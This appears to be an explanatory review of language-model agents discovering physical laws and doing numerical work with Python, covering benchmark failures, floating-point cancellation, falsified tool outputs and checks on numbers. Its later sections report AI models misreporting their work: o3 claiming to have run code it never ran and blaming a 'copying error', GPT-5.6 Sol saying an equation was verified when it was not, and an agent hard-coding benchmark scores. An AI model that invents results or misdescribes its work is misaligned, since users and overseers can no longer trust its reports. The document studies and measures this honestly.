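For the 11 public worlds, Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify every run that missed the prediction threshold, including its own.

| Main cause | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Simulation failed when particles came close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments did not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Code did not match the reasoning | 5 | 0 |
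| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored a warning from the fitting routine | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early | 3 | 0 |
| All failed runs (of 55) | 30 | 20 |

Numerical work remains an obstacle here, though not because of imprecise multiplication. In one world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the law in four of its failed runs, but its code mishandled a test particle that passes straight through the centre, where the force grows without limit. One version of the code sent the particle to x = −252.

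The fitting routine sometimes returned the evidence a model needed to see that it had the wrong system. In the world with three kinds of particle, GPT-5.5 received four fits in a row with a loss of about 13 and kept the same kind of law. In a world with ten invisible sources, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near some particles that was 6.7 times what the visible particles could cause, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In the other Claude runs on that world, the model made the visible particles heavier until the predicted distant motion matched the observations.

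The classification covers only runs with poor predictions, so it leaves out runs with good predictions but poor explanations. Those runs would show most directly how a wrong system can still fit the data well.

Noise did less damage than in NewtonBench, where an error of 0.0001 already lowered the scores. Its effect varied between worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the world with a constant drift well at 50% noise, after planning long, repeated runs whose errors would average out. In the screened world, which has only two particles, explanations collapsed above 20% noise. The rubrics are also more forgiving than a test that requires an exact exponent. For the screened force, any estimate of its range from about 1 to 4 gets full marks when the true value is 2.

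### The agent without its tool

Neither study tests the same agent with and without its fitting tool. All eight Stargazer models had Python, and the conventional programs replace the language model, not the tool. Every agent in DiscoverPhysics could request fits, so Wiemann and colleagues' results can't show whether the fitting routine made GPT-5.5 more likely to settle on an answer early.

Removing Python from Stargazer would reveal little, because no model could write out the calculations. GPT-5.2's first periodogram tried 40,000 frequencies on 75 readings, which takes about six million sines and cosines. A more useful comparison would give agents a finished routine for periodograms and orbits and leave them only the decisions. In DiscoverPhysics, removing the routine is practical, and the number of rounds could stay the same. It would also help to record how many kinds of law an agent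 considers in each condition.

### Later models

Newer models have apparently not been tested on Stargazer, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reran DiscoverPhysics in *EvoSCM* with software that makes the agent keep several competing hypotheses, each written as a set of cause-and-effect equations. Each hypothesis has to predict the result of the next experiment before the agent runs it, and the agent picks experiments on which the predictions differ most. GPT-5.5 passed 27.3% of the worlds within five attempts without the software and 63.6% with it. Its explanation score rose from 52% to 75%, and its prediction error fell about a hundredfold. GPT-5.5 without the software scored lower than in Wiemann and colleagues' study (27.3% against 36.4%), so the gain is best measured within *EvoSCM*.

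When Zhao and colleagues replaced the chosen experiments with random ones, the explanation score fell from 75% to 47%. Keeping only one hypothesis gave 63%, and writing the hypotheses as ordinary text gave 48%. The full version required the agent to write equations, so part of the gap between 48% and 75% may come from computing predictions rather than from weighing hypotheses.

The paper gives no direct score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, but it reports a test in which a smaller Qwen model received GPT-5.6 Sol's finished equations. The Qwen model's explanation score rose from 31% to 74%, compared with 63% when it received GPT-5.5's equations. Its score with these equations depends mostly on what the larger model discovered, so this is indirect evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol discovers more than GPT-5.5.

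Software that saves lessons from earlier attempts also helps, much like the written advice in Stargazer. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on DiscoverPhysics and other tasks. On the two hardest levels of the paper's own physics puzzles, models without saved lessons almost always failed, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% and 76% with them.

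*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without curve fitting that scored whether a model identified the correct law separately from whether its experiments supported its report. The team placed 12 models in simulated rooms, each with one altered law, and didn't tell them to look for anything. The models could push balls, build instruments and write a report. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and backed it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did both. Its experiments supported its reports in 97.6% of runs, but the reports named the full law in only 19.0%, often because it had not tested how far the effect reached. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports met the standard for evidence. When the team told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave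 it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

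## Wrong outputs and program runs that never happened

In the experiments described so far, Python nearly always returned the right value for the code it received, and the mistakes lay in what the models computed or concluded. But a number that a model attributes to Python can itself be wrong, either because the program returned a wrong value or because the model made up the output without running anything.

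### A correct formula that returns 0

The expression (1 − cos x)/x² approaches 0.5 as x shrinks, because cos x is about 1 − x²/2 for small x. A model that wants to confirm this limit numerically might try x = 10^−8:

```python
import math
from mpmath import mp

x = 1e-8
print((1 - math.cos(x)) / x**2)                 # 0.0
print(0.5 * (math.sin(x/2) / (x/2))**2)         # 0.5

mp.dps = 40                                     # 40 digits
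y = mp.mpf('1e-8')
print(mp.nstr((1 - mp.cos(y)) / y**2, 15))      # 0.5
```

The first result is wrong, and Python prints it without a warning. The true cosine is 1 − 5 × 10^−17, but the largest number below 1 that the 64-bit format can hold is about 1 − 1.1 × 10^−16. The cosine therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the subtraction leaves 0. This is called catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error.

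At x = 1.1 × 10^−8 the same formula gives 0.918, because the cosine rounds to the next lower floating-point number. At x = 10^−4 the result is correct to about eight digits. Trying smaller values of x, usually a sensible way to find a limit, makes the answer worse here.

The second line of output is calculated with the identity 1 − cos x = 2 sin²(x/2), which avoids the subtraction. The third is calculated with the original formula in mpmath, a Python library that works with any chosen number of digits. Forty digits are plenty because the subtraction loses only about 16 of them.

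### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models notice when a tool returns a wrong value. The study gave five models of the time 300 short calculations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result that the researchers had altered by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and were up to 47% less accurate than without a tool. The prompt told them to refer to the tool's output, which explains some of the copying.

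The weaker models improved most when a short note in the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. When the models reasoned before answering, the note raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81% and GPT-4 from 86% to 89%. A confidence score for each result and a checklist of possible errors worked about as well. Neither would be easy to provide in practice, because the team calculated the scores from the right answers and wrote the checklist to match the errors it had planted.

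Models were better at judging a result than at replacing it. When they only had to accept or reject it, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 79%, even without a warning. A warning led the smaller models to reject many correct results too. All the models rejected far fewer wrong results when the true answer was above a million, where a calculator is most useful.

Later work confirms that errors without an error message are the hardest to recover from. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes PALADIN, a training method that raised agents' recovery rate for execution errors from 23.75% to 89.86%. It also describes ToolMaze, a test in which recovery fell most when the tool returned corrupted output without signaling an error.

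### Falsified Python output in 2026

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, repeated the idea with a Python interpreter and 14 newer models. The models evaluated 300 expressions, including products, logarithms and powers, to three decimal places. Software intercepted the interpreter's output and multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2 for small errors, or between 2.01 and 101 for large errors. It also reversed the sign for half of the problems. The table shows how often a model gave the false number as its answer.

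| Model | Correct without a tool | Gave the false number, small error | Gave the false number, large error | Small error, only problems it could solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
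| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

The last column matters most, because a model that can't do a calculation has little choice but to trust the tool. On problems they could solve alone, the models still gave the false number a third of the time, and about half the time when it had the right sign. They were more easily misled on powers and logarithms than on addition. On the word problems of GSM-Hard, the rate was 21.4%. Yang and colleagues didn't test the strongest models with falsified code output. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the false answer about half the time when given falsified web search results.

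Some models identified the problem but gave the false number anyway. Two Qwen models, whose full chains of thought are visible, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they then gave the false number. In 73% and 64% of those runs, they had written down the correct value. Conflicts appear much less often in summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, but the summaries may omit them. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false information included a warning to the user.

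Six models adopted 40.2% of false outputs when they received them as a tool's reply, but 1.8% when the same outputs appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the models could call the tool, so greater trust in tool replies is only one possible explanation.

Instructions helped the six models less than the warning had helped GPT-3.5. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%, and telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered it to 31.2%. Neither instruction reduced accuracy when the tool worked. Further calls may have helped little because the factor seems to have been fixed for each problem. In that case, rerunning the same program would return the same wrong number, though printing 2 + 2 would have given something other than 4.

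Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models just after the first tool reply. The classifiers distinguished true outputs from false ones almost perfectly. Strengthening the corresponding pattern inside the models generally made them adopt fewer false numbers but seldom led them to the correct number.

### Python runs that o3 made up

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no code tool. When users asked for something that calls for a program, o3 often wrote that it had run Python and gave the supposed output. In one conversation it wrote that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another it gave a large prime number that it had supposedly tested with a program. The number wasn't prime, and when the user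 objected, o3 wrote that the mistake came from a copying error.

The testers noticed the behaviour in their own conversations with o3. They then had another language model hold many more conversations with it and searched the transcripts for invented actions. They reported that these were frequent, and more common in OpenAI's reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and o3) than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the conversations were meant to provoke false claims, they don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

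Transluce offered several explanations without settling on one. A model trained with a code tool may keep writing as if it has the tool when it is run without it. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do something. OpenAI's software also removed o3's chain of thought after each turn, so when a user asked how it had got a number, the model had no record of its reasoning and could only write a plausible account.

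Halstead and Westover describe a similar case, in which o3-mini had to work out the result of a piece of code by following it exactly as written. They suggest that the false claims may come from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, but also list other hypotheses.

Sometimes the software around the model contributes to invented tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong answers by 13 models and found invented tool use in 0% (GPT-4o) to 42.5% (a small Llama-based model) of them. The software in an interpreter loop usually pauses the model once it has written its code, but in this set-up it did not. In 462 of the 469 such runs in which a commercial model never called a tool, the model wrote the tool request and the final answer in one go. The software accepted the answer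 and ended the run before the tool ran, so the answer contained the result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this set-up and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

Users don't always notice when a model invents program output. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four real conversations in which a model presented such output as the result of running code. Users challenged some false claims of this general kind but not others.

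### Invented results in the models of 2026

Completely invented program runs seem to have become rare in strong models. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere and looked for answers that falsely claimed to have run a program. They confirmed ten cases, eight by ClimateGPT, a family of climate-specialised models, and two by the mid-sized Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none by frontier models, but they searched for telltale wording and could have missed less obvious cases.

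A milder form did occur in a strong model. One problem about the spread of an odour required Turner's published coefficients. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its program used Briggs's instead. Python ran the program correctly, but the model's description of the program was false.

OpenAI found a more serious case while monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this hadn't happened. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the expected value to the result instead of deriving it from the integral. OpenAI reports that such behaviour is rare in absolute terms. In a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use, the model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

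OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further improvement. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, including reports of checks the model never made, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention this. The tests were deliberately difficult and omitted the standard instructions OpenAI gives models in its products, so these ratios indicate a trend between models rather than a rate users would see.

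Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing results in 84.8% of prompts that asked for something beyond its abilities, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often written fake tool calls and replies, as if a program had run. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Both sources are second-hand accounts of Anthropic's own tests.

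Code that does run can also produce made-up results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a paper written by the agent Kimi Code, whose program contained hard-coded benchmark scores. The program generated its "measurements" by drawing random numbers around those scores, without testing any model.

### Checking a number

An execution log shows whether a program ran. Many chat interfaces display the code and its output in a separate block, and developers can record every tool call. The log has to come from the software that ran the code, because a model can convincingly imitate tool output in its answer. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for agents that plan genome edits, automates a version of this check. It counts a number as invented if an answer states it as fact and no tool call produced it.

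Even if every call in a log succeeded, the returned values may be wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks tool replies against rules. The software caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. In about two thirds of the runs where a corrupted value spread to later steps, the agent still passed the task.

Re-running the code exposes an output that the model made up, provided any random numbers start from the same seed. It won't expose a faulty program, because (1 − cos x)/x² gives 0 at x = 10^−8 every time, and a script with a hard-coded answer always returns that answer. Changing an input can expose both faults. The hard-coded answer stays the same when it should change, and the formula's result jumps from 0 to 0.918 when x goes from 10^−8 to 1.1 × 10^−8, though it should hardly change.

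A reader can catch large errors with a rough estimate, without a computer. The approximation cos x ≈ 1 − x²/2 gives 0.5, which rules out both 0 and 0.918. For 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, rounding the first number to 10^9 gives about 1.2 × 10^17, enough to catch a reversed sign or a missing digit. A rough estimate can miss smaller errors. Among the small errors that kept the sign in Yang and colleagues' experiment, about half changed the number by 10% or less. A reader can find those by computing the same quantity with a second method, such as the sine formula instead of the cosine one, and comparing the digits.
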